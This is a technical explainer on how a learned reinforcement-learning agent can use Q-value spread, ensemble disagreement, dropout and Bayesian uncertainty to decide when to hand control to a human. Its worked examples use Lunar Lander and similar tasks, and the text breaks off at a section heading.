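# Using Q-value variance and Bayesian network uncertainty to decide when a learned agent should defer to a human

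## How a learned agent hands a decision to a person

In machine learning, an agent is a program that picks one action after another to carry out a task, such as steering a robot or playing a video game. Many agents learn to do this by trial and error or by copying an expert. A learned agent tends to do well in most situations and badly in a few. Human-in-the-loop control addresses this by letting the agent act on its own most of the time and having a person pick the action in difficult moments.

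If a person has to notice the difficult moments, they must watch the whole run, which gives up much of the benefit of automation. The agent can instead trigger the handover itself, using a number it computes as it runs. Singi, He and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*: the robot makes mistakes if it requests help too rarely, but if it does so too often, the expert has more work than the arrangement saves. The number therefore has to be high at the moments when the agent needs help, and the candidate numbers measure quite different things.

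Two kinds of agent matter most here. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns by trial and error how much reward each action will bring. A Bayesian behaviour-cloning policy copies an expert and also outputs a measure of its own uncertainty. Du, Hasan and Kamboj tried both in a course project, *Human-in-the-loop Shared Control*, using a small simulated task simple enough to illustrate most of the ideas.

That task is *Lunar Lander* from Gymnasium, a library of test environments for learning agents. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a landing pad. Eight numbers describe its state: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of turning, and two that show whether each leg touches the ground. The agent can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine, and fuel is unlimited. The score rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down,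 and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3, a safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100. An episode (one attempt) ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, and it counts as a solution if the total is at least 200.

### The request loop

At every time step the program runs through the same sequence:

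1. The agent observes the current state, here the eight numbers.
2. It computes the action it would take on its own.
3. It computes an uncertainty signal for the same state. The Bayesian agents of Du and colleagues do this by running the network 50 times and adding up the variance of the outputs over the four actions.
4. It compares the signal with a threshold.
5. If the signal is on the safe side, the agent carries out its own action. If not, it makes a request: a person supplies the next action and the agent carries that out.

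Then the craft moves, a new state arrives, and the loop starts over. Each request therefore yields one action, and a difficult stretch can produce several requests in a row. Du and colleagues' trials averaged around six to eight requests per landing attempt. Singi and colleagues use the same loop with a different signal, the variance of the total reward.

For most signals, a low value means the agent can safely act on its own. The simplest signal in the project by Du and colleagues is the opposite. It needs only one ordinary network, and the agent requests help when the variance across the four Q-values is *small*. Depending on the threshold, the person controls anywhere from none to all of the run.

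### What a Q-network learns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards. A state *s* is the description of the situation that the agent works from. An action *a* is one of the moves open to it, and a reward *r* is the number that the environment gives back after the move. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for a little less:

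R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's expected return if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy can simply choose the action with the highest value.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the DQN to play video games from the raw screen image. It is a neural network with the state as its input and one output per action, so a single pass gives every Q-value at once. During training the agent mostly takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one. After each step, the training procedure has a better-informed estimate of what the action was worth:

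target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. A move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it. Suppose a step brings a reward of −0.3, the highest Q-value in the next state is 120, and γ is 0.995. The target is then 119.1. If the network's output for that action was 100, training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the output and the target.

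The target contains the network's own estimate, so errors in that estimate can compound. DQN training counters this with a target network and a replay buffer. The target network is a copy of the Q-network that supplies the Q(s′, a′) term. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, training updates this copy only after a set number of iterations, which keeps the targets fixed in between and lowers the risk that training diverges. The replay buffer stores past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, and training draws random batches from it. Consecutive steps are very similar, and Mnih and colleagues point out that random draws break up this correlation. Drawing from the buffer also lets training use each step many times.

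In Lunar Lander, a trained DQN produces only four numbers per state. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) note in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that each output is just a mean, with no estimate of uncertainty. Anyone who wants an uncertainty signal has to build it from the pattern of the four numbers or from extra networks or outputs.

### Copying an expert, and drifting away

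Behaviour cloning needs no reward. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to reproduce an expert's recorded action in each recorded state. For a choice among a few actions, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual penalty as −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action, so the penalty grows as that probability falls.

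The weakness is that the agent trains on states from the expert's runs, but in use its own actions determine which states it reaches. For example, suppose the expert always descends upright over the pad. If the copy fires a side engine a moment late, it ends up tilted a few degrees further than in any recording. No example covers that tilt, so the next action is closer to a guess, and the tilt grows. A low error rate on the recordings therefore guarantees little about whole runs, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses.

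*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps. With one error per thousand states and a run of 200 steps, the worst case is 40 mistakes per run, compared with the 0.2 expected from multiplying the error rate by the number of steps.

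How fast the error grows depends on the type of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for continuous actions, such as a throttle setting, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) summarises results showing that for discrete actions, the growth can be polynomial or absent. The four-action version of Lunar Lander is in this milder class.

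Gaps in the agent's training data can be addressed during training. Ross and colleagues let the learner act, have the expert label the states it reaches, and retrain on the enlarged data. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording can address the gaps without repeated sessions, because the recordings then include recoveries. Asking for help at run time instead leaves the gaps in the data and brings in the expert when the agent reaches one, which works only if the uncertainty signal rises there.

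### Two sources of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Suppose no training run ever put the lander near the left edge of the screen with a 60-degree tilt. There is a right action in that state, but the agent has had no chance to learn it. It would probably learn it from a few hundred practice runs starting in that position.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and more data cannot remove it. For example, Lunar Lander has an optional wind setting, but the eight numbers the agent observes do not include the wind. With wind on, the agent can take the same action in the same observed state twice and land softly once and hard the other time. More landings would help it estimate the probability of each outcome, but it still could not predict the next gust.

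Aleatoric uncertainty, like epistemic uncertainty, can justify a request. In the navigation experiments of Singi and colleagues, the agent observes only a small patch of a grid map, and some places look identical to it. The same move leads to the goal from one such place and into a wall from another. Further training does not help, because the observation lacks the information needed to tell them apart. The expert has the full map and can resolve the ambiguity. The decision to ask should therefore depend on whether the person has something the agent lacks, which is usually not the case when the uncertainty comes from a gust of wind.

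A Bayesian neural network measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that training leaves unresolved, by keeping a probability distribution over its weights. Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight, although many other settings would have fitted the data about as well. The Bayesian network keeps all of these settings and gives more probability to those that fit the data better. In the simplest version, each weight has a mean and a spread. The program draws a complete set of weights at random, runs the state through the network, records the output, and repeats. The outputs agree closely where training data were plentiful, because every plausible setting has to fit those data, and they scatter where data were absent. The variance of the outputs is the measure of uncertainty. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce a similar collection of outputs with less computation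 or a simpler method.

### Four things a signal may track

A state may be unfamiliar to the agent, its outcome may be uncertain, the agent may be going to fail from it, or a person may be able to do better. Any of these can be true without the others, but people tend to confuse them by calling all these signals "uncertainty" and assuming that high uncertainty means a good moment to ask.

Suppose a lander is high on the screen, drifting sideways at an angle that never came up in training. Although the state is unfamiliar, the lander has height to spare and unlimited fuel, so even a mediocre policy may well recover. Asking the person for help here takes their attention and gains little.

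Suppose the wind is on and the lander is just above the pad, moving slightly too fast. The agent encountered this state thousands of times in training, but the outcome is still uncertain because whether it receives +100 or −100 depends on a gust.

A policy that always brakes too late will fail even on a calm day. Such a policy is plausible, since Du and colleagues found that their trained controllers all tended to come down fast and land hard. Because the state is familiar and the result is the same every time, neither novelty nor chance gives any warning of the failure. Singi and colleagues argue that low return variance marks states where outside help has less to offer, because the agent is certain of the outcome. This is reasonable when that outcome is a good landing, but not when it is a crash that a competent pilot would have avoided.

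Whether a person can do better than the agent depends on when the agent asks for help and on the person's skill. In two of the trials by Du and colleagues, a request came near the end of the descent, the person cut the landing speed sharply, and the score was high. But a request made a fraction of a second before impact is too late for anyone to act on, even if a crash is certain. A beginner at the keyboard may also do worse than the agent throughout the descent.

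Robotics researchers have started to separate these cases explicitly. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that a robot can be uncertain about the exact movement and still succeed at the task, since there are, for example, several good ways to grasp a cup. Their robot acts when it has a suitable option, asks a verbal question when the instruction is ambiguous, and requests a physical correction when none of its candidate movements would work.

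*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) goes further on the fourth property. It criticises earlier systems for basing requests on the robot's competence, uncertainty or risk without considering whether help would be useful. Its network predicts two scores, one for the progress the robot will make alone and one for the progress it would make after an intervention. The robot asks mostly when the first score is low, and in those cases it asks more often as the second score rises. Twenty participants supervised a walking robot in ten-minute sessions. With the learned policy, the robot raised 10.7 alerts per session and explored 678 square metres, compared with 17.0 alerts and 596 square metres under a fixed rule. The fixed rule only checked whether the robot had stopped moving or stopped covering new ground, so the study does not show how an uncertainty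 signal would have compared.

### Scoring a signal

To measure how well a signal detects failures, an evaluator must first define failure, for instance as a crash within the next 50 steps if the agent continues alone. Each recorded state is then either a failure case or a safe case. For a given threshold, the true alarm rate is the share of failure cases in which the signal crosses the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it does. Loosening the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds.

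The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure case gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose three failure cases have signals of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four safe cases have 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three failures and wrongly flags one of the four safe cases. The failure case has the higher signal in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

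An agent whose uncertainty signal has a good AUROC can still make many needless requests for help, because failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 steps are dangerous, a signal with a 90% true alarm rate and a 10% false alarm rate produces 9 useful requests and 99 useless ones.

Calibration is a separate matter. Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they are the right size, so that, for example, 90% intervals contain the true outcome 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022) tested this for Q-values by running 100 episodes from the starting state and comparing the actual returns with the predicted range. None of the three methods tested was well calibrated, and most of the errors were underestimates. This may matter less for requests than it sounds, because halving every reading ruins the calibration but keeps the ranking, and halving the threshold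 as well restores the same requests. Poor calibration is a problem when someone wants to read the threshold as a real probability or use it for another task.

None of these measures involves the person. To include the person, the evaluator has to let them help and measure the benefit. Singi and colleagues vary the threshold and plot average return against the number of expert calls, so that two signals can be compared at the same number of calls. A single ratio is easier to misread. Jiang and colleagues report progress per alert, the total area explored divided by the number of alerts, which rises whenever alerts become rarer, even if the area stays the same. They describe it as a measure of the whole mission, not of each alert's effect. To measure the effect of help, they ran each of 40 simulated robot states twice under closely matched conditions, once with help and once without. Help added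 an average of 7.7 square metres of exploration.

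## The spread of one network's Q-values across actions

The cheapest signal comes from comparing a trained DQN's Q-values with one another, which needs no retraining. The action spread in a state *s* is the variance of the Q-values across the A available actions:

V(s) = (1/A) Σₐ (Q(s, a) − Q̄(s))²

Here Q̄(s) is the average Q-value in that state. If a Lunar Lander network outputs 13, 10, 9 and 8, the average is 10 and the action spread is (9 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 3.5.

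The four Q-values are predictions for different actions, not estimates of one quantity. Their variance shows how much the predicted return depends on the choice of action, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### Asking when no action stands out

Du and colleagues have the agent ask when V(s) is *low*. They reason that one high Q-value and three low ones single out an action, while four similar values leave the choice close to random. They call the method a baseline and acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy for uncertainty, since the values may be similar because all the actions lead to similar returns. In that case they expect more requests but no loss of performance, because the person should still pick the best action. That is fair if the person is competent and requests have no downside. With a limited advice budget, however, asking when the choice doesn't matter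 leaves one fewer request for later.

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) traces the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value to a 1996 thesis by Jeffery Clouse, who used it to approximate a learner's confidence. Clouse's learner asked a teacher for advice when its confidence was low. It probably matters a lot that this learner was still in training. A network that has not yet experienced the consequences of its actions may give them all similar values, so a small gap can indicate ignorance. After training, similar values more often mean that the actions are similar. Torrey and Taylor likewise consider the gap in a fully trained agent a better indicator of the state's importance than of the agent's confidence.

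### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for the states where a wrong action is costly. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. The left side is the expected loss from choosing an action at random instead of the best one. On an empty highway it is small, because a slight change of speed or steering makes no difference. When the car in front brakes hard, it is large. Du and colleagues took this rule as their starting point and reversed its direction.

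For policies that output action probabilities, Huang and colleagues also define critical states without Q-values. A state is critical if the entropy of the probabilities is low, meaning that the policy gives most of the probability to a few actions. This works because their training method rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can while still scoring well, so the policy concentrates probability on a few actions only where doing so improves its score. In practice they found the Q-value version more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as the clipping of extreme actions.

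Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use exactly the formula for V(s) given above, but treat a *high* value as the sign of a critical state. They define a state's importance as the amount by which choosing an action reduces the variance of the return:

importance(s) = Var[R | s] − E[Var[R | s, a]]

The first term is the variance before the agent picks an action, and the second is the average variance that remains afterwards. The difference is the variance of the Q-values across actions, which equals V(s) if every action is equally likely. In the game Breakout, the DQN's V(s) was high when the ball was falling and the paddle had to move towards it. In a later frame, where the paddle was certain to hit the ball whatever the agent did, the state was no longer critical.

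### Showing people the critical states

In Huang and colleagues' work, people see a policy's critical states in advance and then decide for themselves when to take control, without requests from the agent. The researchers tested this in two online studies.

The first study used Pong, a table tennis video game, and 72 participants in six groups. Five groups each saw a hand-made set of critical states, which was either correct or had a single flaw, such as a missing state or a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone said whether they would take control in each of six game situations, two of which were critical. Almost half of those who had seen the policy handle both kinds of critical situation correctly still chose to take control in those situations. People who had seen it take a wrong action chose to intervene significantly more often in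 two of the six situations.

The second study used two trained driving policies and 60 participants. The first policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once per 700 time steps. The second had trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed about once per 640 time steps, and failed in some simple traffic situations that the first handled. One group of participants saw ten critical states per policy, another watched each policy drive for a minute, and a third saw random states. Only the group that saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). That group also took control less often overall. Trust ratings also favored the better policy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

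This is reasonable evidence that critical states help people tell a better policy from a worse one. It is weaker evidence about handing over control at run time, because participants judged selected situations on a questionnaire and never had to take control themselves.

### Importance advising

Torrey and Taylor apply the same idea to a trained program that teaches another program. The teacher watches the student learn and can suggest an action only a fixed number of times. In importance advising, it does so when

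I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

reaches a threshold, with the Q-values taken from the teacher's own network. In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 suggestions, roughly half the steps in one well-played game. Students learned slightly faster with importance advising than when the teacher spent the budget on the first states it saw, although the difference was not significant for every pairing of teacher and student. They did better still when the teacher could see the student's intended action and saved its advice for mistakes in important states. An important state is therefore not necessarily one where the student needs help.

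*Max minus min* is also pessimistic. As *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out, the measure assumes that the student will take the worst available action. A beginner might do so, but a trained agent seldom does.

### Three states, two opposite rules

Suppose the low-variance rule has a threshold of 100 and the critical-state rule has a threshold of 50. The table shows both rules applied to three states with four actions each, assuming the Q-values are accurate.

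| Q-values | V | Max − mean | Low-variance rule | Critical-state rule | Would help change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | Ask | Do not ask | No, every action is equally good |
| 20, −100, −100, −100 | 2,700 | 90 | Do not ask | Ask | No, the agent already picks the good action |
| −100, −100, −100, −100 | 0 | 0 | Ask | Do not ask | No, it is too late |

The two rules disagree in all three states, and asking a person does not help in any of them. If the Q-values are accurate, the agent does not need help, so either rule can be useful only when the Q-values are partly wrong.

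The critical-state rule is useful when the network correctly identifies a state where the choice of action matters but ranks the wrong action highest. For example, only one action may save a lander close to the ground, and the network may have learned to recognize such states without learning to pick the right engine reliably. A person can then prevent a crash.

The low-variance rule is useful when a network gives similar values to actions with very different results. It can also help when all four values are −100. If the values are low because the agent itself flies badly from there on, a skilled pilot who keeps control for several steps may still land the craft. But V is also 0 when all four values are 10, so the agent would ask just as readily when nothing is at stake.

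Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, tested two opposite rules for when a partly trained student should ask for advice in Pac-Man. The student asked either when the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values was above 50 or when it was below 30. Both rules sped up learning compared with no advice, and their results did not differ significantly.

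The rules performed differently when the teacher screened requests and stepped in only if the state was important by the teacher's Q-values and the student was about to make a mistake. The small-gap rule did worse than a student that asked at random half the time, because it rarely led the student to ask in important states. With the large-gap rule, students learned about as fast as under a teacher who watched constantly, and the teacher looked at about 64,700 states instead of 72,400. The screening somewhat favours the large-gap rule, since the teacher measures importance with the same formula. Amir and colleagues also expect the result to depend on the task. Pac-Man has many fatal mistakes, and they think rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity would be more useful where most mistakes are reversible, as when a robot maps new territory.

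### Where the numbers mislead

Thresholds on the action spread depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best behaviour unchanged but multiplies the Q-values by 10 and their variance by 100, so a V of 3.5 becomes 350. Even with fixed rewards, a good threshold for one agent may not suit another. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the best threshold for *max minus min* ranged from 20 to 250, depending on the teacher and student. Karino and colleagues avoid the problem by marking the top 10% of recently visited states. But an agent that used this rule to request help would ask about equally often in an easy run and a dangerous one.

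The variance also cannot distinguish a state with only one good action from a state with only one bad action. The Q-values (20, −100, −100, −100) and (20, 20, 20, −100) both have a variance of 2,700, although a random choice is three times as likely to end badly in the first case. *Max minus mean* does distinguish them, since it is 90 in the first case and 30 in the second.

When there are many actions, a single disastrous one can have little effect on some measures of spread. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car on a straight, empty road that would hit a wall only if it turned suddenly. Suppose there are 200 steering actions, of which 199 are worth 20 and one is worth −100. *Max minus min* is 120, but the variance is only about 72 and *max minus mean* is 0.6. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting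 each action by the probability that the agent takes it, so that a sharp turn it would never make counts for very little. This may come closer to what people regard as critical.

For a request rule, the most serious limit of the action spread is that it does not show how accurate the Q-values are. If every Q-value is within *e* of the truth, the action with the highest Q-value has a true value at most 2*e* below that of the best action, however close the Q-values are. A near-tie is therefore harmless when *e* is small, but when *e* is large the agent may be badly wrong whether the Q-values are close together or far apart.

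The network outputs four Q-values for any input, including a tilt that never occurred in training, and one of them may be far above the rest by accident. The variance is then high, so under the low-variance rule the agent acts without human help in the kind of state where it most needs it. Detecting this error requires a second estimate of the same Q-values, for instance from a separately trained network.

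### What the signal can still do

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the gap between an agent's highest and lowest Q-values with the average reward it lost, over many simulations, when its next few actions were replaced with random ones. The relationship was noisy, but in the shooting game Beamrider, the gap just before a DQN-based agent died was in the top 5% of all values in 22% of cases, compared with about 5% for a signal unrelated to death. A person who stepped in only when the gap was in the top 5% would therefore be present for about a fifth of the deaths. The paper also reports a higher figure, 47%, but that comes from an agent that outputs action probabilities, so it is not evidence for Q-values.

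Grushin and colleagues explain that the gap rises before a fatal mistake because the network has learned from similar situations that the choice of action matters, even if it chooses badly this time. This is the case in which the critical-state rule is useful.

They also convert the gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions in a row that the agent could take while losing, with about 95% confidence, no more than a chosen amount of reward. This margin has a practical meaning, so people don't need to interpret raw Q-values. For the DQN-based agent and a tolerance of one unit of reward, the margin averaged 4.7 actions over whole games. It was still 4.5 four steps before death, then fell to 2.5 at two steps and 2.0 at one. Most of the warning came within the last two or three steps, which leaves a person almost no time to react.

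Timing matters less when people use the Q-value gap after a run or during training. An engineer can use it to find the few decisions worth inspecting in a long recording. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it also works for choosing which runs to show people to summarize a policy.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same notion to decide which of a language-model agent's actions to train on. They resampled a web-search agent's actions in 294 states and found that over half had almost no effect on the final result, while about 10% had a large effect. The critical states had higher entropy, contrary to the entropy rule of Huang and colleagues. This follows partly from the definition, because an agent that always picks the same action in a state shows no variation there, however bad the alternatives would be.

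## Disagreement between several estimates of the same Q-value

In an unfamiliar state, two networks with different random starting weights are unlikely to make exactly the same accidental error. With K estimates of each Q-value, the network disagreement for an action is their variance:

D(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

Here Qₖ is the k-th estimate and Q̄ is the average of all K. Unlike the action spread, D compares estimates of the same value. It should be small where the training data determine that value and large elsewhere, but this depends on how the estimates are produced. Most methods for producing them come from research on exploration, in which a learning agent seeks out actions of uncertain value, but a rule for requesting human help needs only the variance.

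### Bootstrapped ensembles

The simplest method is to train K separate DQNs, which multiplies the cost by K. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, cut the cost by splitting one network near its output. The early layers are common to all the estimates, and K separate "heads" each output a full set of Q-values. Their implementation ran about 20% slower than an ordinary DQN. Training works like this:

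1. Each head starts from its own random weights.
2. At the start of an episode, the program picks one head at random, and the agent follows that head's Q-values until the episode ends.
3. After each step, the program draws a 0 or a 1 for each head and stores these marks in the replay buffer with the step. A head trains only on the steps marked 1 for it.
4. For each head, the program runs the usual DQN update, taking the target r + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′) from that head's own target network.

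The marks imitate the bootstrap, a statistical method that measures uncertainty by refitting a model to random resamples of the data. On Atari games, agents scored about as well without the marks, when every head trained on every step. Osband, Blundell and colleagues suggest that the heads stayed diverse anyway because they had different starting weights and different targets. The games are also deterministic, so the recorded steps contain no noise to resample. In a curve-fitting test with noisy data, resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates. The similar game scores are weak evidence about the variance itself, since they measure how well the agents learned to play.

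Sharing layers makes the heads less diverse. If the shared layers turn an unfamiliar state into the same internal features as a familiar one, every head receives the same misleading input.

### Random prior networks

The members of an ensemble can agree because the training data vary too little. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) fitted networks to eleven points in a row, the first ten with the value 0 and the last with the value 5. The members of a plain ensemble barely disagreed, even far outside the data. Those of a bootstrapped ensemble disagreed beyond the last point but not before the first, because any resample of zeros is still all zeros. An agent that has only seen zero reward would therefore be certain that there is no reward anywhere else.

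Their remedy is to add to each trainable network fₖ a second network pₖ, whose random weights never change:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

The constant β sets the size of this "prior". Training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws random weights for every fₖ and pₖ and freezes pₖ.
2. It adds each new step to the memory of member k with probability one half.
3. It computes the target from the whole sum, r + γ max (fₖ + βpₖ)(s′, a′), using an older copy of fₖ and the same pₖ.
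4. It adjusts fₖ alone until the sum fits the target.

Suppose β is 1, the correct value in a familiar state is 10, and two priors output 3 and −2 there. Training brings the trainable parts to 7 and 12, so both sums are 10. In an unfamiliar state, the priors output −4 and 5. If the trainable parts still output 7 and 12, the sums are 3 and 17. The members disagree because the trainable parts were not trained to offset the priors in that state.

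For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure yields exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution implied by the data and the prior, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Even so, the ensemble with priors was the only method tested that ever achieved a positive score in a task where the agent had to swing up a pole and earned reward only while the pole was upright and centred. The constant β needs tuning because a small value lets the members agree too early and a large one slows learning.

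### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout needs only one network. During training, each pass switches off a random selection of units so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all units stay on after training. Monte Carlo dropout continues the switching:

1. The program draws a random set of units to switch off.
2. It runs the state through the remaining network and records the Q-values.
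3. It repeats this K times with a new random set each time.
4. It takes the average for each action as the Q-value and the variance as the uncertainty.

Charpentier and colleagues used 80 passes per state and switched off each unit with probability 0.2.

The programmer chooses the dropout probability, and it stays the same however much data the agent collects. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that repeating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A thousand observations of the same result should leave less uncertainty than one, but dropout gives the same uncertainty for both.

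They also work out a very simple case, a linear network that adds up *d* units, each kept with probability *q*, to predict a single constant. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of its output satisfy

σ = μ √((1 − q)/(dq))

With 100 units and q = 0.8, σ is 5% of μ whether the network trained on ten observations or ten million. A value of 100 also has a hundred times the variance of a value of 10, even if the agent has learned both equally well. In this model, a fixed variance threshold would therefore trigger requests where the estimated Q-value is large, regardless of the amount of data.

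Dropout variance can still fall during training. In the 2016 curve-fitting test, it fell to almost zero near the data, even where the data were noisy. Osband and colleagues think that a large network, trained long enough, may fit every data point under every dropout pattern. The variance therefore depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the length of training, as well as the amount of data. Some variants learn the dropout rate from the data, which improves the approximation, but there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves.

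### Bayesian layers

In a Bayesian layer, let *m* and σ be the mean and standard deviation of a weight. Computing the exact posterior over all the weights is infeasible, so variational inference looks for the closest distribution of a simple form, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. One training step looks like this:

1. For every weight, the program draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets w = m + σε.
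2. It computes the Q-values with these weights and their squared error against the targets.
3. It adds a penalty for the distance between the weight distribution and a prior distribution fixed in advance.
4. It adjusts every *m* and σ to reduce the total.

If the prior for each weight is a standard normal distribution, the loss is

L = (1/2v) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; w))² + Σ_w ½(m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where yᵢ is the target for the i-th recorded step and *v* is the assumed variance of the noise. Random shifts in the weights add to the first sum, so it favours a small σ. The second sum is lowest at m = 0 and σ = 1, so it pulls σ back up. The first sum grows with the number of data points and the second does not, which means that the weights' spread can narrow as data accumulate. Dropout with a fixed rate has no such mechanism. After training, D is the variance across K draws of the weights.

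Treating the weights as independent makes the computation manageable but can understate the uncertainty. A DQN's moving targets cause a more serious problem, because the training loss does not carry uncertainty from one state back to the previous one.

### Uncertainty from a single pass

Charpentier and colleagues also equipped DQNs with two methods that need no repeated sampling. One is deep kernel learning, in which an encoder network turns the state into a short list of features. For each action, a Gaussian process then predicts the Q-value from the similarity between these features and a set of learned reference points, and gives a variance with the prediction. The variance is small near the reference points and rises to a preset maximum far from them. It does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

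An evidential network instead predicts a distribution over the possible means and variances of the return. In the version by Charpentier and colleagues, an encoder again produces features. For each action, a density estimator measures how common such features were in training and turns this into an amount of evidence *n*, while a decoder proposes the distribution's parameters χ. The network then blends them with a vague prior:

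χ_post = (n₀χ₀ + nχ)/(n₀ + n)

With n₀ = 1 and n = 99, the prior has a weight of 1%. For features that never occurred in training, *n* is close to 0 and the vague prior has nearly all the weight, so the uncertainty is high.

*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version with closed-form formulas. The distribution has four parameters, here written *m*, ν, α and *b*. The Q-value is *m*, the aleatoric uncertainty is *b*/(α − 1), and the epistemic uncertainty is *b*/(ν(α − 1)), so ν works like a count of observations. With *b* = 8 and α = 5, the aleatoric uncertainty is 2, and raising ν from 4 to 40 cuts the epistemic uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.05. But the formulas alone do not ensure that ν is small in an unfamiliar state.

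Charpentier and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that the uncertainty from deep kernel learning and from their own evidential network becomes high as the numbers describing the state grow without limit. A lander with a 60-degree tilt is unfamiliar, but the eight numbers describing its state are of ordinary size, so the proof doesn't guarantee high uncertainty for it. The encoder may still give it the features of a familiar state.

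### One score per state

A request rule has to reduce these variances to one number. Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP) is a method for agents that ask for advice while they learn. In it, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, average the disagreement over the A actions:

μ(s) = (1/A) Σₐ D(s, a)

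The agent's network had five heads on shared layers, and the agent chose actions by averaging the heads' Q-values. In a small grid world with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole, it asked for advice when the variance μ(s) was above 0.11. This threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33, a large share of the possible range.

The score is noisier with fewer heads. Da Silva and colleagues saw sudden spikes with two heads when the agent met new situations, but a smooth curve with 100. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) shows that for extremely wide networks, the variance measured from K members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Its typical relative error is therefore √(2/(K − 1)), which is 141% for two networks, 71% for five and 24% for 35. Averaging over actions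 can reduce the noise, but with five heads the threshold is still applied to a rough estimate.

Suppose three networks estimate the first of two actions at 4, 5 and 6, and the second at 1, 5 and 9. The variances are 0.67 and 10.67, so the RCMP score, their average, is 5.67. Both actions have a mean of 5, so the action spread is zero. The action spread would also be zero if all three networks estimated both actions at 5, but the RCMP score would then drop to zero.

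The score can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the three networks output (0, 2), (10, 12) and (20, 22) for the two actions. The variance is 66.7 for each action, so the score is 66.7, far higher than in the first example. But every network ranks the second action first, and by the same margin. The networks disagree about how good the situation is, not about which action is better. If their ranking is right, asking the human for one action would probably not change what the agent does.

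RCMP loses this information because it treats each action separately. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the ensemble as a distribution over whole lists of Q-values, one list per network, which preserves the link between actions.

### Measuring the chosen action only

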